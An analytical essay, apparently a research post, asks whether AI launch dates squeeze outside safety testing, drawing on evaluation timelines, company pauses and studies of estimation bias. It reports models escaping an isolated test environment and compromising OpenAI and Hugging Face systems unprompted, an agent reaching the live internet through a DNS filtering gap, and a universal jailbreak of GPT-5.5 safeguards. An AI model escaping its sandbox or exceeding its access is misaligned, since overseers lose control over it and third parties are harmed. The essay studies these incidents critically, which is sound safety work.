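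GPT-5.5 improved more in hacking than in biology. CAISI saw no broad increase in dangerous biological capabilities compared with a version of GPT-5 without the usual refusals, so SecureBio's eight days may have been reasonable. In that time SecureBio ran its standard tests, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. In hacking, GPT-5.5 completed about 90% of the British institute's expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, up from 71% for GPT-5.4. It is unknown whether OpenAI gave the institute more time as a result, because the system card doesn't date the institute's work.

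### Late versions and unfinished tests

Cases where a model is late or faulty test the two hypotheses better. Of the evaluations covered here, only METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has dates for such a problem. METR sent OpenAI its draft two days after the warning about the bug and published its report a week after it.

This is what we would expect if the launch date determined how long testers had, but OpenAI might also have moved the launch to allow the rerun. We can't tell without knowing the planned launch date. METR still managed the rerun, so the compressed schedule did less damage than the dates suggest.

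Anthropic described its arrangement with outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", with a very rapid turnaround. The British institute received an early snapshot on a Monday and had five working days before the model launched the following Monday. A company that planned its launch around outside tests would have little reason to give short notice, although Anthropic may have relied mainly on its own tests and treated the outside ones as supplementary.

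Some evaluations were incomplete when the models launched. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second version two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released one, and planned to repeat its tests after the release.

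The British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one technique that defeated its safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. Experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response. The institute could not check whether the final ones worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

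Other outside red teamers also attacked the safeguards, and the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak verified in their campaigns. But the people who had found the universal jailbreak were best placed to say whether OpenAI had fixed it. Their original attack took hours, so a retest would probably have taken days once OpenAI had supplied a working version. This case is the clearest sign in the public record of a release date taking priority over a test. It still involves only one test among many, and companies have postponed other launches to finish safety work.

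### Rival launches and GPT-5.2

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. If both companies released each model as soon as its tests were finished, they would seldom launch on the same day. But a company can match a rival's date by holding back a finished model, which takes no time away from testers. METR published its report on Opus 5.5 on launch day, so at least one outside evaluation was ready in time. To find out whether either company rushed, we would need to know how much time its testers were expecting when the company heard about its rival's plans.

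The same problem affects GPT-5.2, which OpenAI reportedly hurried to release in December 2025. miclchen's list has no testing time for it, and METR's list of evaluations includes no OpenAI model between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. OpenAI may have skipped outside tests to save time, but these gaps don't establish that.

METR's silence may have a more innocent explanation. Its November report included a six-month forecast, which already covered GPT-5.2 as long as progress stayed on trend. METR's next report on an OpenAI model came soon after those six months ended. The forecast did not cover biological weapons or other misuse, so it can't replace the rest of the safety testing.

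If GPT-5.2 was rushed, the available dates don't show whether it lost only some polish or some safety testing as well.

### Washington before London

Governments can also shorten the time testers get. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

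Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the British institute first. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, but said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access.

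The British testers therefore had no time to test Mythos 5.1, and commercial competition may have had nothing to do with it. The reason was probably national policy, so counting this case as a rushed evaluation would probably misattribute it to the launch schedule.

The order of testing can still make a tight schedule worse. Suppose a company plans to launch in 20 working days, and the British and American governments each need 15 for testing. If they test at the same time, both can finish with five days to spare. If the British have to wait for the Americans to finish, they get only five days unless the company postpones the launch by ten. A company that keeps its date can truthfully say that the American review delayed the British tests, but it has still chosen to shorten those tests rather than postpone the launch.

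The Trump administration soon reversed the restriction, so American developers could again give the British institute early access, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Companies still choose whether to give that access.

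## When have companies moved a date to finish safety work?

OpenAI and Anthropic have postponed launches or training to finish safety work at least six times since July 2025, so the launch date does not always come first. Customers hardly notice delays to training.

| What the company held back | How long | Stated reason | What was to end the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss | About 3 weeks, July to August 2025 | More safety tests | Finishing the tests |
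| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | From April 2026; a similar model came out about 2 months later | Its hacking ability | Better safeguards, on a later model |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, August 2026 | An escape by its models, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in the next one | Unclear |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, September 20 to October 1, 2026 | An agent reached the internet | A verified fix and further security testing |
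| General release of new Anthropic models | Not public; announced November 2026 | Misuse filters below the company's standard | Better filters |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least 6 weeks, November 2026 to January 2027 | A higher standard of security and alignment | A January date, unless progress falls short |

The list is probably incomplete. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested may or may not be among these.

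### Launches that waited

On July 11, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the launch of the company's open-weight model, planned for the following week. He wanted time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and said he did not know how long they would take. Because the weights would be public, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model if a later test had gone badly. The model came out on August 5.

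This fits a need-driven schedule, but OpenAI gave the model away, so the delay cost it no direct sales. Altman had also already postponed the model once, in June, because OpenAI's researchers had come up with something he thought was worth waiting for. The date was evidently not very firm, which made it easier to move again for safety.

Anthropic had more to lose when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because it could have sold access to its best model. It stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so it could have released the model without breaking its own rules. About two months later, on June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with new safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

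Limited computing capacity may have made it easier for Anthropic to restrict access. If the company did not have enough chips to serve a large model to everyone who wanted it, it lost fewer sales by restricting access than it might seem. This is a guess, since Anthropic did not give it as a reason. A company can also still use a model that it withholds from customers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, describes a later model, somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, that Anthropic kept for internal use only.

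The later hold on general releases is stronger evidence against the view that release dates drive safety decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed it on November 30, 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Amodei said the company paused releases until it could improve the classifiers, "pushing back some model launches" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

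In Amodei's account, a company delayed launches of products it meant to sell and tied the new dates to a piece of safety work. But he doesn't name the delayed models or give their original dates, so the delay could have been three days or three months. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5 before the UK AI Security Institute could check the repaired safeguards.

### Pauses after an escape

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 followed visible failures. In July, its models broke out of their isolated environment while taking hacking tests with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

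On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra and was slowing work on it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Critical is the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, cited the escape and the evidence about Astra, and the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI seems to have chosen two weeks to fit its calendar, though it may also have estimated that the repairs would take that long.

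OpenAI kept testing Astra, and on September 1 it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach the Critical level and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating. Not all of that time was spent testing, but OpenAI had full access to the model and was assessing only one kind of danger. Most of the outside testers with published dates had fewer than 25 days for everything they were checking.

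OpenAI's September pause began when an agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web reached a public chatbot. It did so through a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume only after it had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming of the system".

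This condition specifies work and no date, which fits a need-driven pause. But it is weaker than it looks, because it required OpenAI to do more red teaming without stating what result would be good enough. OpenAI did make one clear sacrifice when it decided not to restart the affected run and to begin a new one with more alignment measures, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models, as 北京商报 also reports. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days after the escape. The pause may delay later models by up to 11 days.

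In a similar case that summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests and disclosed three escapes. It then froze some of its training environments and suspended training it considered non-essential, so the suspension was presumably a small sacrifice.

A launch date is most likely to influence managers before a model escapes, when they have to weigh a delay that is certain against a harm that may never happen. After an escape, they no longer have to estimate how likely one is. OpenAI wrote after the September escape that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not access the live internet. More testing might have exposed this mistake earlier. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop to repair a failure it knows about, but weak evidence that it had allowed enough time to look for unknown ones.

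### Six weeks in a close race

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and weight security, so it moved the start from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

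If Anthropic's nearest American rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of Anthropic's lead. Against a Chinese rival six to twelve months behind, it uses up between 12% and 23%. The delay is large as a share of the lead, but that share measures what Anthropic gives up and doesn't measure how long the safety work takes. Securing a model's weights takes the same time whether the nearest rival is three weeks or three years behind, so six weeks could be a painful sacrifice and still be too short to finish the work.

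Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic plans to fix vulnerabilities, build highly restricted computing clusters, clean its training data and replace outside software with its own. Some of this work was already under way, but replacing outside software alone could easily take a company more than six weeks. To base a delay on need, a company would estimate the time for each job and add up those that have to be done before training.

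Amodei's promise to extend the delay ties it to the safety work. Johnson quotes the promise that Anthropic will wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". But the company will be judging its own progress, and a further delay will be harder to accept in January than the first one was in November. If Anthropic has a three-month lead and a rival keeps going, the first six weeks of delay leave it about seven weeks ahead, and another six would leave it one week ahead. If the work is unfinished in January and Anthropic still waits, that will be much better evidence of a schedule based on what the work needs than the original announcement was.

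Estimates of how much the delay slows progress also differ. Anthropic has not stopped its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect on progress is much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from Anthropic's separate 14-day wait before it uses new models for research, if the company keeps to it as AI speeds up.

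Two or three days is about 5–7% of six weeks, so if Lifland is even roughly right, Anthropic is giving up far less progress than the length of the delay suggests. It also loses few sales for now, because its current models stay on the market, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The delay can still help safety, because engineers get six weeks to secure the weights whether or not research slows down.

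### What makes a delay easier

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape, but the gpt-oss delay did not, and by Amodei's account neither did Anthropic's delay of pretraining. More of the cases fit the explanation that the company had a lead over its rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which is otherwise critical of Amodei, the media scholar Dave Karpf described Anthropic as winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026. A company with a lead can use some of that time for safety work and still launch first. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the company's safety framework as committing it to hold back only when it is ahead. On that reading, the time available for safety depends partly on how well Anthropic's competitors are doing.

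The gpt-oss delay fits this pattern less well, because Chinese companies were already strong in open-weight models in 2025. Anthropic probably lost less ground to OpenAI than it would have in a normal autumn, because OpenAI paused too. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, says OpenAI had to slow down by about the same amount, but its two pauses add up to 25 days, compared with Anthropic's 42, and the first covered only part of its training.

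Anthropic may have lost more ground to Google. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent gains to AI helping to improve itself. If Anthropic only matched its rivals' pace, Google's gains would have given it a reason to start training sooner.

Another commenter, Archimedes, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would barely have set the company back, because a company with limited computing capacity can't do everything at once. Archimedes offers no evidence for this, and Anthropic's training schedule isn't public. A third commenter, Jacob Young, replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

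Political pressure was also growing. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came shortly before a change of power in Washington and amid calls for new restrictions on AI. Amodei used the essay to propose his own legislation, and Anthropic's voluntary delay makes the proposal more credible.

Governments can also stop a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. A week into the halt, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that it was slightly more likely than not to last beyond July 1. A halt like this may make a model's release safer, but it doesn't show how a company schedules its own safety work.

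### Delays as publicity

A company can benefit from announcing that it has put safety first. Amodei describes this as part of Anthropic's strategy. He writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at Anthropic. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. If he is right, competition can also lead companies to spend more time on safety work.

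Investors did not seem to mind the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, and its shares had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. They had recovered to about $92 before the announcement, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. Still, that day's trading gives little reason to think shareholders would have punished Anthropic for waiting.

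Karpf doubts that a company's moral concerns and its interests can align in this way. He remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI's risks but not concerned enough to delay the stock market listing. His point about priorities is fair, but postponing the listing would not in itself have given anyone more time to test a model. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

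A delay can improve a company's image and still be necessary. But it improves the company's image only if the public hears about it, and a six-week pause makes headlines while ten more days for outside testers before a routine launch would not. A company that cared mainly about its reputation would therefore have good reason to announce an occasional long pause but little reason to lengthen its ordinary testing.

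## Can a release date bend an honest estimate?

Before most launches, someone asks the testers how long their work will take, and the company plans around the answer. Even honest, conscientious testers can underestimate, because people tend to be optimistic about their own work and a number they have just heard pulls their estimates towards it.

### Optimism about one's own work

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. People predicting how long a task will take usually think through its steps and imagine them going well, instead of looking at how long similar tasks took. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) gives the example of academics who carry home a full briefcase every Friday. They expect to finish everything that weekend, even though they know they have never got past the first job or two.

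Buehler and his co-authors asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, or 64% longer. This comparison excludes four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% submitted by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted a date for the case in which everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met even that date.

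The students' predictions were still informative, because those who predicted later dates generally submitted later. A tester may likewise underestimate how long two evaluations will take but be right that one will take twice as long as the other.

Students' theses are very different from safety testing, but *Backward planning* notes that researchers have found the same optimism in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work. Buehler and colleagues cite an older study of professional engineers, who consistently expected to finish overhauling power station equipment sooner than they did. Estimating in groups may increase this optimism. The Psychologist describes three studies in which people estimating together were even more optimistic than people estimating alone, and a team usually writes a company's testing plan.

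The planning fallacy isn't universal, though. *Planning for the planning fallacy* (Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck, 2012) analysed about 4,000 public and private projects from two sources. Almost every project from one source went over budget, while those from the other had little or no overrun in cost or time.

These studies all found optimistic estimates without any competition. An AI company with no rivals would probably underestimate the time and cost of its safety testing too, so a test that overruns is not by itself evidence of competitive pressure. Competition distorts an honest estimate only if it makes the estimate lower than it would otherwise have been.

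### Wanting to finish early

A release date could distort an honest estimate by making people want to finish early. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) compared people who expected a tax refund with people who didn't. Those expecting a refund predicted they would file their returns sooner, but they filed no sooner than the others. However, the researchers couldn't control who was due a refund, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

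An earlier thesis by one of the three, MacDonald's *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (1995), avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random. People solved two timed sets of anagrams and then predicted their time for a third. Some could win money by finishing quickly and some by predicting accurately. In the second of two experiments, the prize for speed led people to predict shorter times, but it also made them work faster. Those who could win it were more likely to dismiss their earlier times and expect to improve, while those who could win the accuracy prize were more likely to average their earlier times.

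A wish to finish early can shorten the estimate, the work or both. If testers who are eager to launch get through the same tests faster, their lower estimate is correct. Testers may also want more time, since they are likely to be blamed if they miss something dangerous. Motivated optimism is therefore a plausible cause of short estimates, but only when the tester hopes to finish early.

### A number already in view

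Anchoring can shift a tester's estimate even when the tester doesn't want a particular answer. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, from 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for those who had seen 65.

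Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested one version of this idea in four studies with 898 people. If it were right, people with less time to adjust should have stayed closer to the number, but the researchers could not confirm that they did. A low number may instead bring quick and easy tasks to mind. People may also assume that anyone who mentions a number has a reason for choosing it.

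In *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004) looked for anchoring in the estimates of software professionals who knew how long a customer expected a job to take. The expectation strongly affected their estimates, even though they knew the customer was no judge of how long the work would take. When asked afterwards, they said it had influenced them only a little or not at all.

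In another experiment, software professionals estimated how many hours a task would take. The median estimate was 160 hours among those told nothing about the client's expectations, 300 among those told that the client expected about 800, and 100 among those told 40. When the client's expectation was four hours, an absurdly low figure, the median fell to 60.

Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook published a similar experiment in 2005, which Aranda describes in detail in a master's thesis. The 23 participants, mostly computer science graduate students, estimated how many months a software project would take. Their documents included a comment from a manager at the client company who admitted having no experience with software. In one version the manager guessed two months, in another 20 months, and in a third made no guess. The mean estimates were 6.8 months after the low guess, 17.4 after the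 high one and 8.3 without a guess.

A launch date that comes too soon resembles the two-month guess, and the experiment provides only weak evidence about the effect of that guess. The difference between 6.8 and 8.3 months was not statistically significant, and was very unlikely to be with nine people in one group and six in the other. The results are compatible with the low guess reducing estimates by about six months or raising them by three.

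A much larger study found that a low number clearly lowered estimates. Løhre and Jørgensen (2016), in *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates*, reported experiments from Løhre's doctoral research, which involved 381 professional developers. According to Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time*, developers estimated about 60 hours for a searchable library system, but those first asked whether it would take less than ten hours estimated 30. For a different task, a question about 1,000 hours raised the average estimate from 40 hours to 160.

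Most of these participants lost nothing if their estimates were wrong, but Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, paid 93 people for accurate estimates as well as for fast and correct work. Participants judged whether statements such as "47 is greater than 52" were true, and continued until they had 400 right answers. Before estimating how long this would take, one group had to say whether it would take more or less than three minutes, and another whether it would take more or less than 20. On average, the three-minute group estimated 393 seconds, the 20-minute group 868, and a third group, which was given no number, 577. The work took all three groups about the same time, between 741 and 791 seconds.

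People who heard no number also underestimated, by 164 seconds on average. The three-minute group underestimated by 358 seconds. Nearly half of that error would presumably have occurred without the anchor, so hiding a launch date from testers would probably not make their estimates accurate.

The table compares the low numbers in these experiments. The last column shows how far the typical estimate moved, as a share of the gap between the low number and the estimate people gave without a number.

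| Task | Low number | Estimate without it | Estimate with it | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library system | 10 hours | 60 hours | 30 hours | 60% |
| Programming task, low client expectation | 40 hours | 160 hours | 100 hours | 50% |
| Programming task, absurd client expectation | 4 hours | 160 hours | 60 hours | 64% |
| Software project | 2 months | 8.3 months | 6.8 months | 24% |
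| Comparing numbers | 3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 46% |

If a tester would otherwise say 30 days and the launch is 12 days away, closing 24% to 64% of the gap would lower the estimate to between 18 and 26 days. The typical estimate did not fall all the way to the low number in any of these experiments.

### Deadlines and the way of asking

A launch date is a deadline, which differs from an estimate of how long the work takes. Buehler and colleagues tested the effect of deadlines directly by giving 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Half had one week to do it and half had two. On average, students with one week predicted they would finish after 3.9 days and finished after 4.3, while students with two weeks predicted 7.9 days and finished after 9.1. Only about 4% of the students mentioned the deadline when they wrote down what they had been thinking as they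 made their predictions.

This result shows that a deadline can strongly affect a forecast without the forecaster mentioning it, so a company can't rule out an effect by asking its testers whether the launch date influenced them. It doesn't show that the deadline changed the students' view of how much work the tutorial involved. They were predicting when they would get round to a short task, and those given more time could reasonably expect to finish later.

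A deadline may also influence predictions more when people think about it before predicting. In one of the team's other studies, students wrote down their deadlines for school projects before predicting when they would finish, and their predictions closely followed the deadlines, with a correlation of 0.87. In another, students predicted first and reported their deadlines a week later, and the correlation was only 0.23. But the two studies had different students and projects, and nobody assigned the order at random, so something else may explain the difference.

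Managers can also bring the date into the question by asking what testers can finish before the launch. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, tested this kind of question on 54 employees of a web development company. Some estimated the hours for a whole project. Others first said how much of it the company could complete in a week with about 30 hours of work, then estimated the hours for the rest. The total should have been the same either way, but the median was 220 hours for those who estimated the whole project and 85 for those who started with the week.

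When the researchers repeated the experiment with other professionals, the medians were 200 and 120 hours, and this time the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect may be smaller than the first result suggests. Still, a manager planning a launch would naturally ask "What can you test in 12 days?", and that question seems to produce more optimistic estimates than "How long do these tests take?"

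### Experience, money and warnings

Professional experience reduces anchoring but doesn't eliminate it. The experienced estimators in Aranda's experiment averaged 7.8 months after the low guess and 17.8 after the high one, about the same as the other participants. Lorko and colleagues note that in Løhre and Jørgensen's research, developers with longer careers were less affected and gave more accurate, though still biased, estimates.

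Repeating the task helped somewhat. Lorko's participants estimated and did the work three times, and heard the number only before the first round. The three-minute group's average estimate rose from 393 seconds to 472 and then 520. By the third round it was no longer significantly below the estimate of people who had heard no number, but it was still 19% below the time the work took. Nobody told the participants how long they had taken, and the number from the start still influenced their answers when they were asked afterwards how long the last round had lasted. Testers who rely on their memory of earlier evaluations may therefore still be influenced by an old anchor when they make a new estimate.

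Warnings seem to do little to keep a suggested figure from swaying estimates. In the experiment with the 800-, 40- and four-hour expectations, estimates shifted even though the researchers told everyone to disregard what the client expected. They also shifted in Aranda's experiment, where the manager said the guess might be wrong and asked for a better estimate.

Training did better. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) compared developers who had attended a workshop on biases in judgement with those who hadn't. Anchors shifted estimates by about 1.2 standard deviations without the workshop and 0.7 with it. However, most of the improvement was with the high anchor, and a company racing to launch will usually supply a low one.

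### Estimates by real companies

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate these effects. Participants in the web development study spent no more than ten minutes on their estimates, while a company planning a major evaluation can spend days and ask several people. Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad therefore ran a field experiment. They paid 46 outsourcing companies in various countries to estimate the work for the same five software projects. Each company received either the original specification or a version with changes that were misleading or should not have affected the estimate.

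*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (2011) describes a study of four alterations to a software specification. One shortened the specification without changing its content. Another mentioned how little work had gone into the old system, and a third said that the client expected an unrealistically low cost. The fourth called for a short development period, starting a few months later. The effects on the estimates were much smaller than in comparable laboratory experiments. Aranda, who reviewed the study, notes that most of the effects seemed to be present but were often too weak to be statistically significant.

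The short development period had the strongest effect, and it is also the alteration most like a launch date. Companies estimated less work when the client wanted the project finished quickly. If anything they should have estimated more, because finishing sooner takes a larger team, and people in larger teams spend more time coordinating. An AI company that adds testers to meet a launch date also has to allow for this extra coordination.

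This field experiment is better evidence about the size of the effect than any of the laboratory studies, since these companies estimate software projects for a living. It suggests that a launch 12 days away would reduce an honest 30-day estimate by less than the four to 12 days that the laboratory results imply. But each company read about the deadline in a document from a client. An AI company's testers may hear their launch date in every meeting for two months, and the experiment didn't test the effect of such repeated reminders.

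### Work that shrinks to fit

Everyone in Lorko's experiment had to give 400 correct answers, so anyone who underestimated the work overran. Safety testing has no such quota, so testers who run short of time can try fewer ways of drawing out a model's abilities, read fewer transcripts or skip a repeat run, and still hand in a report on the day they promised.

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick argued in 1986 that an estimate changes the software project it is supposed to predict. As Aranda summarises their point, a project with a short estimate takes less time than the same project with a long one, because people have fewer resources and lower their expectations. The product may be smaller or worse as a result. Comparing the estimate with the time the project took is therefore a poor test of whether the estimate was right.

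Suppose the tester planning the 30-day evaluation of a much more capable model, described earlier, hears that the launch is 18 working days away and estimates 18 days. That leaves time for the setup, the report and only two of the five four-day rounds. The company's records would then show that the evaluation took 18 days, as estimated. They would not show that three rounds were dropped unless someone had written down the original plan.

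Planners can then repeat the mistake with later models. A planner who looks up how long the last evaluation took will find 18 days. Reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's time from the records of similar projects, would produce the same figure, because it corrects for optimism only if the earlier teams did all the necessary work. Published testing times have this problem too.

Work can also expand to fill the time available. Testers with 40 days might spend all 40 on an evaluation that needed 30, and an earlier release date would then save ten days without making the model less safe. The time testers spent, whether short or long, therefore doesn't show how much time the work needed. A list of planned tests, written before anyone set the date, would at least show which tests they dropped.

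### A tester who knows the launch date

Suppose a company tells its lead tester that a new model will launch in 12 working days, then asks how long the testing will take. As in the experiments, the tester has a number in mind before estimating, the work is hard to predict, and the estimate depends partly on judgement. The tester is also predicting their own work, which is where the planning fallacy usually appears. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other people would finish a task, the observers overestimated how long it would take.

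A launch date from the chief executive carries authority, which the experiments were mostly designed to remove. Aranda had participants read the manager's guess instead of hearing it, partly so that they would feel less need to please anyone. He concludes that the bias he found was probably a mistake in judgement and not a social response. A real tester may be subject to both. Jørgensen and Grimstad tried to separate the two in an experiment with hundreds of paid developers from several countries, described by It Will Never Work in Theory (2012). They found bias in every country.

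Experienced testers also have better defences than most participants had. They may have run the same tests on six earlier models and logged how long each step took. For a small update, they can base the estimate on those logs, so a release date can't influence it much. The risk is greater for a model with new abilities, because nobody yet knows how many rounds of redesign its tests will need. A testing mistake could also do the most harm with these models.

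Anchoring can also raise an estimate. A launch 60 days away could make a tester overestimate a 30-day job. A release date leads to too little testing only if it comes sooner than the work requires, and competition makes such dates more likely. Competition could therefore lower the estimate of a tester who has never thought about rivals.

The experiments also suggest when anchoring probably isn't the explanation. Low numbers pulled estimates part of the way down, so an anchored tester with 12 days left might say 22 days. If the estimate is exactly 12 days, someone more likely worked backwards from the launch date, either by openly cutting tests or by misstating how long they take. Flyvbjerg (2021) argues in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* that honest bias explains most errors when little is at stake, as in a laboratory, and that deliberate distortion matters more as the stakes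 and pressure rise. A frontier model launch is closer to the high-stakes, high-pressure end of that range.

### An experiment on AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have tested any of this on people who evaluate AI models. Public information can't settle the question either, because companies publish how long testing took but rarely how long the testers expected it to take, or whether they knew the launch date when they made their estimate.

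Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment to test whether a release date changes estimates. They could recruit evaluators from companies, government institutes and nonprofits and give them the same file on an imaginary model, with its known abilities, the staff and computers available, and a fixed list of questions for the tests to answer. One group would learn that the launch was 12 working days away, another that it was 60, and a third would see no date. Everyone would estimate the working days needed and list the tests they planned to run.

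Without the list of tests, researchers couldn't distinguish a lower estimate for the same work from an honest estimate for less work. They could also tell half the participants that their manager would see the answer. If the 12-day launch lowered estimates only in that half, a wish to please the manager would explain the result better than anchoring. If the file were based on a real evaluation that had run without a deadline, researchers could also check which group's estimates came closest to the actual time.

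The main difficulty is finding enough people. In Aranda's group without an anchor, the standard deviation of the estimates was about half the mean. If evaluators differed as much, estimates averaging 30 days would have a standard deviation of about 16 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-day effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 110 people in each group, which may be more than they could recruit from such a small profession. They could use fewer people if they had each person make estimates for several models, some with a launch date and some without, and compared that person's estimates across the two conditions.

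## When does it pay to understate the time or cost?

A tester whose launch is 12 days away might honestly estimate 22 days for work that needs 30. Another tester might know that the work needs 30 days and still say 12, because a higher figure would delay the launch. The second tester's estimate is strategic misrepresentation, a term Jones and Euske used in 1991 for distortions that officials plan in response to the incentives of the government budget process. The best evidence comes from railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, because researchers can compare the public estimate with the final cost.

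### Planners who changed the numbers

Martin Wachs, a scholar of urban planning, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American public transport projects, for a series of articles that included *When Planners Lie With Numbers* (1989). Planners, engineers and economists repeatedly told him that they had to "cook" their forecasts to satisfy their superiors, whether or not they could defend the numbers, according to *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002).

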